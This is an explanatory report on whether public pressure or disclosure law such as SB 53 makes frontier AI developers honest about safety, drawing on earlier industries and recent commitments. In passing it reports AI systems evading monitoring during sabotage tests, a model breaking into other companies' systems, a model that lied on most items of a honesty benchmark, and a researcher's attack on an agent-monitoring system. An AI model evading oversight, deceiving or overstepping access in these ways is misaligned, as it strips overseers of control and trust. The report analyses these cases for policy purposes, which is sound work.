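# Public pressure or legislation: which makes AI companies honest about safety

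## What honesty about safety means and how pressure and law each act on it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They test those models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people build biological weapons or break into computer networks, and they see much of what goes wrong in use. For years they decided for themselves how much of this to disclose. Public pressure and legislation now both push them to disclose more, and people disagree about which works better. Public pressure is any penalty that people outside government impose on a company, through exposure, criticism, resignation, boycott or protest. Legislation has so far mostly meant disclosure laws, which make companies publish or report safety information but don't necessarily set a safety standard. A leading example is California's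 *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

An AI company is honest about safety when it truthfully tells outsiders what it knows about the dangers of its models, in time for them to act on it.

### What a developer knows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, lists what developers know and outsiders mostly do not: what data went into training, what safety problems came up during development, and how a model did in internal tests. The same is true of incidents, because when a model does damage during a test, the developer or its contractor may hold the only logs.

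The gap is widest for models that a company uses but does not sell. Developers already give their own models privileged jobs such as writing research code, generating training data and evaluating other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out what outsiders would need to learn about that work, such as how long a model runs without human steering and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Outsiders may see less of this in future. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep research-capable models internal, and only 20% expected a public release. The sample is small, but the participants know the field.

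Most of what the public does learn comes through two kinds of document. One is the system card (or model card), a report that a company publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Some cards contain bad news. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, which summarises the full card, reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability and that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and when OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade that monitoring during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. However, *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that the sections, metrics and risk categories in cards vary so much between companies that customers can hardly compare vendors.

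A safety framework is a company's published rules for assessing dangerous capabilities and for what it will do when it finds them. In most frameworks, the company names a capability threshold, promises to test for it at set times, and commits to particular safeguards if a model crosses it. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, counted twelve companies with frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which they would halt development. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

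### Five kinds of dishonesty, and a case that is not one

The plainest kind of dishonesty is a false statement, such as a company's claim that it ran a test it never ran, or that a safeguard works when its own staff have broken it. An outsider needs internal records to prove such a statement false, and even then it may be lawful. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

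A company can be dishonest through silence, without saying anything false, if it learns of a danger and never discloses it. If it discloses the danger late, the harm from the delay depends on what people could have done in the meantime. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Google went public about seven weeks after it learned that its Gemini model had broken into other companies' systems.

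In selective reporting, a company says only true things but chooses which ones to include. Documentation across the industry leaves plenty of room for this. Across 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that technical categories were present more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical ones were often present less than half the time. When a section is missing, the reader cannot tell whether the results were bad or nobody ran the test.

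The broken promise is different again, because the original statement may have been perfectly sincere. A company undertakes to test every model before release and then, under commercial pressure, releases one first. Outsiders had relied on the promise as information about how the company would behave, and it has become false. (A company that openly rewrites its framework before acting differently has weakened a promise, which critics may dislike just as much, but nobody has been misled.)

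A company may also fail to report a safety problem because it has not noticed it. This is a failure of competence or effort, and calling it a lie leads to the wrong remedy. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to the change log of the full system card (OpenAI, 2026), the company corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, on September 22 because it had set up the earlier evaluation wrongly. For nineteen days, readers had wrong numbers that the company presumably believed. Security flaws can also go unnoticed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Neither a fine nor a scandal would have made Anthropic disclose these vulnerabilities before someone looked for them.

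Outsiders cannot tell whether a company missed a problem or hid it until somebody establishes who knew what, and when. Much of the argument over particular incidents is about this question.

### Why companies might confess unprompted

There is a respectable argument that companies should need neither pressure nor legislation to be honest. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated it with boxes of apples. Buyers can see from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may say nothing. A seller with 100 apples will say so, so buyers infer that a silent seller has at most 99. That gives a seller with 99 a reason to speak, and the same reasoning then applies to each lower number. Economists call this process unravelling. It continues until buyers take silence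 to mean that the box is empty, so every seller with at least one apple discloses the number.

If we apply the apple example to safety results, a developer that publishes none on biological weapons should look to every customer like the one with the most dangerous model. Grossman concluded that a law compelling disclosure is unnecessary where disclosure costs nothing. He thought such a law could even do harm, since sellers who fear lawsuits will overwhelm buyers with irrelevant facts. But his argument assumes that sellers don't lie, either because a law forbids it or because they guarantee their claims. He also warned that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and asked readers to treat the policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

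Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result in a different way. In its model, a salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one, but may not misreport any. If communication is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the salesman ends up disclosing everything. If the buyer can take in only some of the data, the salesman reports the most favourable items and leaves out the rest. Suppose a developer runs 40 tests and publishes the ten best because its readers can digest only ten. Wary readers assume that the other 30 came out no better than the weakest of the ten, so they aren't exactly fooled, but they don't learn how bad the 30 were. This selective reporting occurs even when sellers are honest and buyers are clever.

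### Where the argument fails for AI

The argument holds only if people can check the claims, disclosure costs little, and the audience knows when something is missing. AI safety meets all three conditions poorly, some worse than others.

Checking what companies say about safety is difficult, but it is the most tractable part of keeping them honest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the capability evaluations companies disclose are neither reproducible nor transparent, so the public cannot readily check them. Charnock and colleagues note, however, that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safeguards to attack, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) examines assessment by third parties who can see non-public information. Verification is therefore possible in principle, but under voluntary arrangements the company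 chooses whom to let in and what to show them.

Disclosure carries risks for AI companies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the internal uses, evaluation results and incident reports needed for effective oversight are close to legitimate trade secrets. Details of a safeguard can help an attacker get round it. Admitting that models run for long stretches with little supervision may also attract regulators' scrutiny.

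AI companies have a reason to stay silent that Grossman's apple seller did not, because warning that a model is dangerous also tells rivals that it is capable. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modelled what happens if competitors read warnings this way. In his model, a laboratory with verified evidence of a danger weighs the benefit of alerting defenders against the cost of preparing the report and the chance that a rival will speed up its own research in response. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses more when a rival speeds up, so more advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often, which is a problem for anyone relying on self-disclosure. The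 result is purely theoretical, and Ding concedes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

The last requirement, an audience that knows what is missing, seems the furthest from being met. Buyers can draw conclusions from a seller's silence about apples because they know the seller has counted them. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive, and finds that some bad news then always stays hidden. In an invented example with 100 companies, 40 have tested a model and found it safe, 20 have found it dangerous, and 40 have no clear result. The 40 with good news publish it. Only a third of the 60 silent companies are hiding bad news, so a fair-minded reader has to give each one considerable benefit of the doubt. With internal models, the reader may not even know that there was something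 to test. Grossman partly recognized this problem in a footnote, conceding that a disclosure law appears to have benefits when buyers have no idea what to ask.

Market pressure also assumes that the person who buys a bad product is the one who suffers from it. In SB 53, the California Legislature set the bar for a catastrophic risk at over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or damage above $1 billion. Most victims of such an event would never have been the company's customers, so they could not have punished it by buying elsewhere. Even customers seem to do little to punish thin documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compared the popularity of freely downloadable models with the depth of their documentation and found almost no relation, with popularity accounting for less than 1% of the variation. Corporate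 buyers of a closed model may be pickier than people downloading a free one, so this evidence applies to them only in part.

### When concealment pays

If staying silent does not automatically count against a company, something else has to penalize silence. To see how this could work, suppose a company has discovered a bad fact about one of its AI models. Let D be the company's loss from disclosing the fact, q the chance that it comes out anyway, L the extra loss of reputation when people learn that the company hid it, and F the legal penalty for hiding it.

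A company that discloses pays D for certain. A company that conceals pays nothing with probability 1 − q. With probability q it pays D after all, since the fact is now public, plus L and F. Concealment is therefore the cheaper course when q(D + L + F) is less than D, which rearranges to

q(L + F) < (1 − q)D.

The left side is the expected extra punishment for concealment, and the right side is the expected saving. They are equal when q = D/(D + L + F), and hiding the fact pays when q is lower. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

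| | D | L | F | Concealment pays while q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legal penalty | 100 | 50 | 0 | 66.7% |
| Small penalty | 100 | 50 | 1 | 66.2% |
| Penalty ten times larger | 100 | 50 | 10 | 62.5% |
| Small penalty, reputational loss doubled | 100 | 100 | 1 | 49.8% |
| Penalty large enough to match that | 100 | 50 | 51 | 49.8% |

The penalties of 1 and 10 have some basis in SB 53, which allows up to $1 million per violation. An earlier maximum was $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

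Public pressure acts on L and q. Customers who leave and newspapers that keep covering a story make exposure more expensive. Employees who leak make it more likely, as do independent watchdog groups that check what companies do against what they promised. Law acts on F through fines, and on q through inspections, reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers. L and F are added together in the formula, so a million dollars of fine deters as much as a million dollars of lost reputation. The problem with the small fine in the table is its size relative to a secret worth 100 million.

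The chance of exposure, q, probably deserves more attention than the size of the fine or the public's anger. In the row with the small penalty, a company that puts q at 40% expects to lose 60.4 by concealing and 100 by disclosing, so it keeps quiet. At 70% it expects to lose 105.7 by concealing, so it does better to disclose, although neither the fine nor the public's anger has grown. Public pressure and law can also help each other expose companies. A watchdog can catch a broken promise only if the company has published the promise, which a law can require, and a leak to a journalist can give a regulator a reason to investigate. Being caught breaking a law may also look worse than being caught keeping a secret, in which case the law raises L as well.

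The law catches some kinds of dishonesty more easily than others. According to an analysis written for the California Legislature, SB 53 penalizes companies for failing to publish a required document, making a statement the law forbids, or failing to follow their own framework. These violations correspond fairly well to silence, false statements and broken promises. A company that publishes every required document but includes only its ten best results is harder to catch, unless a court finds the documents misleading as a whole.

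The model assumes the company already knows the bad fact, but a company can avoid learning it by not running the test. A heavier penalty for hiding findings gives companies more reason not to test, unless the law also requires testing. The model also holds D fixed, although a rule that binds every developer may lower it, since no single company then stands out for its candour. A confidential report to a regulator may also harm the company less than a public one. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings makes rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning, whereas paying laboratories to report leads to more warnings and makes rivals respond more strongly to each one.

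People within a company can have different reasons to disclose or hide a safety problem. Some managers will disclose because they think they owe it to the people at risk, even if q is zero. Others expect to have left the company before the secret comes out. Safety researchers who see their employer hide a result may lose heart or resign, which hurts the company even if the public never learns why. A company that fears stricter law may disclose an incident to show legislators that no new statute is needed, or hide it because it would be the best argument for one.

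## What earlier industries showed about pressure and disclosure laws, 1986 to 2019

Before AI, legislators, trade associations and journalists tried to make other dangerous industries more open, and economists studied some of the results. Most of the studies measured whether companies behaved better, not whether they told the truth, so they are only indirect evidence about honesty in AI companies. They do show what happens when somebody publishes companies' figures and when an industry promises to regulate itself.

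### Toxic emissions in the newspaper

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of toxic emissions published by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A manufacturing plant with at least ten full-time employees has to report its releases every year if it processes 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds. The law does not limit emissions, so any punishment for them has to come from neighbours, newspapers, customers and investors.

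*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) examined whether the first release of Toxics Release Inventory data, in June 1989, gave journalists and investors new information. Newspapers were more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures, and the shares of reporting companies did worse around the release than general market movements would predict. In the terms of the concealment model, the law made exposure nearly certain and the public imposed the penalty. But this kind of study measures only the reaction to new information. Investors who already know that a company pollutes heavily have no reason to sell when the official figure comes out, and a fall in the share price doesn't show whether the company then cleaned up. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) found that the market's reaction differed between three heavily polluting industries.

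Published figures reach the public only if someone passes them on. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) used data on 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that the press covered a plant's emissions more when there were more newspapers nearby. The economist Nicholas Sanders found that households knew about the pollution around them but not how much there was, and that they revised their beliefs when the government added more data to the inventory. Earlier studies of households had suggested that residents ignored the inventory altogether.

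It is harder to say whether the inventory reduced pollution. Reported emissions fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999, and the EPA credited publication, together with the citizens' groups and journalists who used the data. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui tested this common belief on petroleum refineries. There is good reason to doubt it, because nobody kept a record of toxic emissions before the inventory, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. Reporting also began across the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group of similar plants that were exempt. Congress tightened the rules on toxic air pollution in 1990, and some of the reductions would presumably have happened anyway.

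The polluters also supply the numbers themselves, and the law lets them estimate their releases instead of measuring them. A plant can therefore report a reduction just by changing its estimation method. It can also fall below the reporting threshold and drop out of the data. There is fairly good evidence that compulsory figures reach the public and hurt companies, but it is still unclear how much of the 40% reduction was real and how much of the real reduction was due to disclosure.

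### A promise with no penalty

Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, responded to Bhopal with its own programme, Responsible Care, which all its members had to join. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution prevention, process safety and dealings with local communities.

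The codes set out practices for companies to follow but no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress once a year, with no outside check required. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

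King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members across 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions from the Toxics Release Inventory by toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions for each year from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

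Larger and better-known companies were more likely to belong to the programme, as one would expect of those with a reputation to protect. So were companies that polluted more than others in their industry. After joining, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, though more confident that it brought no improvement.

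A subtler objection, which King and Lenox raised themselves, is that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately. If so, their candour counted against them in the study, and the same can happen to an AI company that looks harder for dangerous behaviour than its rivals and publishes what it finds.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but mostly among companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn critical attention towards those companies. After an accident, a member could point to the programme's codes as proof that it had followed accepted practice. As long as outsiders couldn't measure its performance, it got credit for membership without making improvements.

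Outsiders could measure Responsible Care's results only because a law had forced chemical plants to publish their emissions. Without that data, the program might have looked successful. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

### The nuclear exception

Defenders of self-regulation usually point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. American utilities founded it after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. INPO sends experienced plant operators to inspect every nuclear plant in the country and shares what they learn. Rees wrote the first detailed account of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, and judged it a surprising success.

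Much of the influence of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) comes from peer pressure among nuclear companies. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quoted nuclear executives who recommended the INPO model to oil companies after the BP spill. One said that when INPO's chief executive calls, "you call him back immediately", and that nuclear companies had known since Three Mile Island that they would succeed or fail together.

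But chemical companies also shared a bad reputation, and their programme failed. The difference seems to be that INPO had a federal regulator behind it. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, described the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which followed up with an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored its peers could therefore lose the right to run its reactor. The nuclear industry was also small, and government regulation had reduced competition within it.

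The blogger Jack Devanney, who is scathing about the commission's inspectors, credits liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear accidents, all reactor operators have to contribute if the damage from one reactor exceeds its own insurance. Each operator in effect insures the others, so it has a financial reason to care whether their plants are well run. Devanney stresses that no statute or executive order created INPO, but he adds that a plant outside it could hardly get insurance. Even on his account, a law gave the operators their reason to police one another.

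The evidence that INPO made reactors safer is weaker than its reputation suggests. Slides by James Ellis, a former head of the institute, show that the median American reactor was available for about 91% of its possible output each year from 2007 to 2014. That is impressive, but it measures reliability more directly than safety. All 26 American nuclear utilities belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison, and the government also tightened its own oversight after the accident that led to INPO's creation. Ellis called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

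INPO also got operators to be honest with one another about problems. On rare occasions it has taken a problem to the regulator, but it does not publish its ratings of individual plants. People living near a reactor may be safer because of this arrangement without being any better informed.

### Volunteering to avoid a law

The threat of regulation may explain more generally why companies restrain themselves. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models voluntary restraint as a way to prevent legislation. In the model, citizens have to inform themselves, organize and lobby to get a law passed. Companies can make that effort not worthwhile by giving the public part of what it wants in advance.

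Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new law would be worth 10 to the public and that campaigning for it would cost 6. Citizens will campaign and come out 4 ahead. If the companies first adopt restraints worth 5 to the public, the law would add only another 5, which is less than the cost of the campaign. Citizens then don't campaign and gain 5 instead of 4, while the companies avoid the stricter rule. Maxwell and colleagues worked out the conditions under which both sides are better off.

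The bargain depends on how easily the public could get the law it wants. If the campaign cost 9 instead of 6, restraints worth 2 would be enough to stop it. If it cost more than 10, the companies would not need to offer anything.

To test the idea, Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that a rise in membership led companies to cut their toxic releases. This measure does not cleanly separate the threat of regulation from public pressure, because people who join conservation groups also write letters to factories and boycott products. But if the theory is even partly right, some of what public pressure appears to achieve is due to companies hoping to avoid a law, and a campaign that could never lead to legislation would achieve less.

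### A letter in the restaurant window

Restaurants in Los Angeles County provide the closest thing to a direct comparison of voluntary and compulsory disclosure. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display a hygiene grade, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, but now each restaurant received a card with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 or a C for 70 to 79.

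Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to adopt the rule. Until a city did, its restaurants received the same card but didn't have to display it. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used the delay to compare mandatory and voluntary display.

| Estimated effect of the grade cards | Posting compulsory | Posting voluntary |
|---|---|---|
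| Hygiene score | +4.40 points | +3.25 points |
| Revenue of an A-grade restaurant | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Hospital admissions for food-related illness | −20% | −13% |

Voluntary posting improved restaurants' hygiene scores nearly as much as compulsory posting did. Jin and Leslie warned against treating this as support for unravelling, because most cities made posting compulsory within the year and restaurants may have been cleaning up because they expected a mandate. If so, the threat of law would explain much of the voluntary result, as Maxwell and colleagues would predict.

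The revenue figures are more direct evidence against unravelling. Where posting was compulsory, restaurants with an A earned clearly more than those with a B. Where it was voluntary, Jin and Leslie found no significant difference in revenue between the grades, or between posting a grade and posting none. They suggest that because news coverage had stressed the compulsory rule, diners who saw no grade in the window assumed the inspector had not come yet. A restaurant could therefore hide a B without losing revenue.

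Higher scores do not prove that kitchens became cleaner. After the cards arrived, many restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking occasional violations to spare restaurants a B. The drop in hospital admissions for food poisoning is stronger evidence because lenient scoring could not have caused it.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited that drop in illness in 61% of the debates that *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) identified. Ho and colleagues had also believed the finding, but they noticed a problem while planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. They went back to the Californian data, extending the hospital records from five years to 26 and adding laboratory-confirmed illnesses.

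One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before the grades were introduced. Contamination at a single large egg ranch appears to have been the main cause. Infections peaked in 1994 and 1995, then fell throughout the region. In 1998, the year Los Angeles County introduced the grades, its salmonella rate fell by about 20%, while the rate in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades, fell by about 41%. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other southern counties, none of which had changed its grading policy, they found the same apparent effect. They also found that the method relied on a false assumption that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. After they corrected this and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison, they no longer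 found a health benefit.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that admissions fell relative to the rest of California. They accepted that the fall was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. The outbreak is the better explanation. Ho and colleagues had looked for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them, and it would be odd for a spillover to work twice as well in Orange County as the rule did in Los Angeles.

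Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so those findings stand, but the scores are now weaker evidence that restaurants became cleaner. Without the hospital figures, it is harder to rule out that much of the improvement came from inspectors scoring more generously. We can still say that diners responded to a simple grade once they could see it. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, also found that reputation alone had not done enough to keep restaurants clean. Belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to keep clean, but franchised branches tended to rely on the good name of the others, and scores still rose when the grade cards were introduced.

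### What carries over to AI

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and able to investigate a single company. They had in mind regulators, independent certifiers, and journalists and campaign groups that publish performance data. Their conclusion seems to apply to AI with little change. So does the approach of the Toxics Release Inventory, in which a law required companies to disclose information and the public acted on it.

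AI safety is harder to report in comparable terms than pollution or restaurant hygiene. A pound of arsenic is the same at every factory. In Los Angeles County, trained inspectors took off five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches, and they carried out about 75,000 inspections in 2003, according to Transparency Policy. AI has no standard unit for the risk that a model will deceive its operators or help someone make a weapon. Test results depend on who designed the test and how hard the testers tried, and a model that passes may still behave dangerously when asked in a different way. A law can require a developer to publish its results, but that doesn't make them comparable with other developers' results.

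Today's AI safety frameworks resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes more than they resemble an emissions figure, because companies set their own targets under both the frameworks and the codes. SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their frameworks, and Responsible Care had no similar penalty. But the penalty doesn't make the frameworks less vague, and a company can keep a vague promise without much effort.

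The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. A regulator or a few journalists can watch a handful of companies far more closely than 1,500 chemical firms. One company's disaster would also probably damage them all, which gives them some of the nuclear operators' reasons to care about each other's safety. But nuclear utilities could share their mistakes without losing business to a rival, while AI developers, as in Ding's model, may fall behind competitors if they share a warning. AI developers also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson pool, so none has to pay when another causes an accident.

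The speed of change in AI may be the hardest difference to overcome. King and Lenox could track 246 chemicals through ten years of reports. Los Angeles revised its restaurant inspection criteria twice within nine months, and the first revision alone raised the average score by about eight points, nearly twice the effect of compulsory grade cards. Jin and Leslie could separate the two effects because they had data on thousands of restaurants that stayed much the same between inspections. AI developers replace their models and tests together, often within months, so when a new system card reports better results than the last one, readers may be unable to tell whether the model is safer or the test is easier.

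## Voluntary promises and how far companies kept them, 2023 to 2026

AI companies made their first major safety promises to a government in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes, the promises were weak because they carried no penalty and nobody outside the companies had the job of checking them.

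### What the companies promised to publish

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the eight commitments in three pages. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws and to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. The remaining commitments covered public reports, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

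The duty to publish came almost entirely from the commitment on public reports. Companies promised to publish each significant new model's safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and results from adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They could leave out results on dangerous capabilities if revealing them would be irresponsible.

The July text covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and the September version only those more powerful than the company's own best. A company could therefore release a new but weaker model without a report and still keep its word. The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

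At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, went further. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below them. The UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in his government's announcement that the companies would provide "transparency and accountability".

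The details left companies a good deal of discretion. A company could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, and the text did not specify who would judge this. It could also change its approach as long as it published its reasons. It had to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", in assessing whether it followed its framework, so it could comply by stating that it involved none.

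Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under such frameworks, the company itself generally decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

### A score for sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check on whether companies kept their White House promises. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. A company got a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the excerpt described. Leaks and news reports did not count. Two researchers separately judged all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors, who attributed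 much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

The average score was about 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
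| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Adversarial testing | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of their weights. (That count includes Palantir, a data-analysis company, to which the tables in one version of the paper give full marks. With Palantir's marks the average would be 23%, with ten companies at zero, and weight security would still come last.)

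A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. A company with excellent security that it never described in public would get the same score as one that left its weights unprotected. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that, apart from the commitment on public reports, the companies had never agreed to publish proof, and that too much detail about security can help thieves.

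They still counted the missing evidence as a finding. The companies had made their promises publicly, partly to earn trust, and more than a year later the public could not tell whether they had kept them. For every weight security indicator, at least one company had published evidence of meeting it, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves. This reasoning supports treating the 17% as good evidence of how little outsiders know about the companies' security, but the figure is poor evidence of how secure the weights are.

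The scoring was lenient in other ways. Companies that make no audio or image models got full credit for marking their output, because they had nothing to mark. The yes-or-no indicators also didn't measure how well a company kept a commitment. A year after the first signatures, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Several paid outsiders for reporting security bugs but excluded important problems with the models themselves. OpenAI got full credit for adversarial testing, although a whistleblower had told the Washington Post that the company squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew the results.

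The results on public reporting are the most relevant to honesty, because this is where the companies had promised to publish. All 16 described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Describing capabilities helps sell a model, so companies would have done it without a promise. Milgrom's model predicts this kind of selective reporting when sellers are allowed to stay silent.

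### Late reports and flexible thresholds

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model for software developers, without a system card. A spokesperson said it was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card. OpenAI had a fair case under the wording of the White House commitments, since it already sold more capable reasoning models. The promise did not cover GPT-4.1, even though many programmers would use it.

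xAI could not use that explanation for Grok 4, which it introduced in July 2025 as the most intelligent model in the world. It published a card about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but in the meantime users had no results to examine. xAI had not signed the White House commitments. It had signed the Seoul ones, in which companies agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but that text set no deadline for each report. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro also came out after the model.

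The Seoul commitments did set a deadline for safety frameworks, and xAI missed it. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI published a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version six months later. The account comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. The fuller version stated unusually clearly that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replied that loss of control may be a greater danger in a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do. That seems right, and if xAI had meant to exempt coding models, it could have said so in the framework it published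 a week earlier.

In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new risk evaluation when performance improves materially. When asked whether it had published one, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. It later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro since the update. If so, people used a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited its predecessor's evaluations.

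### The indices and their publishers

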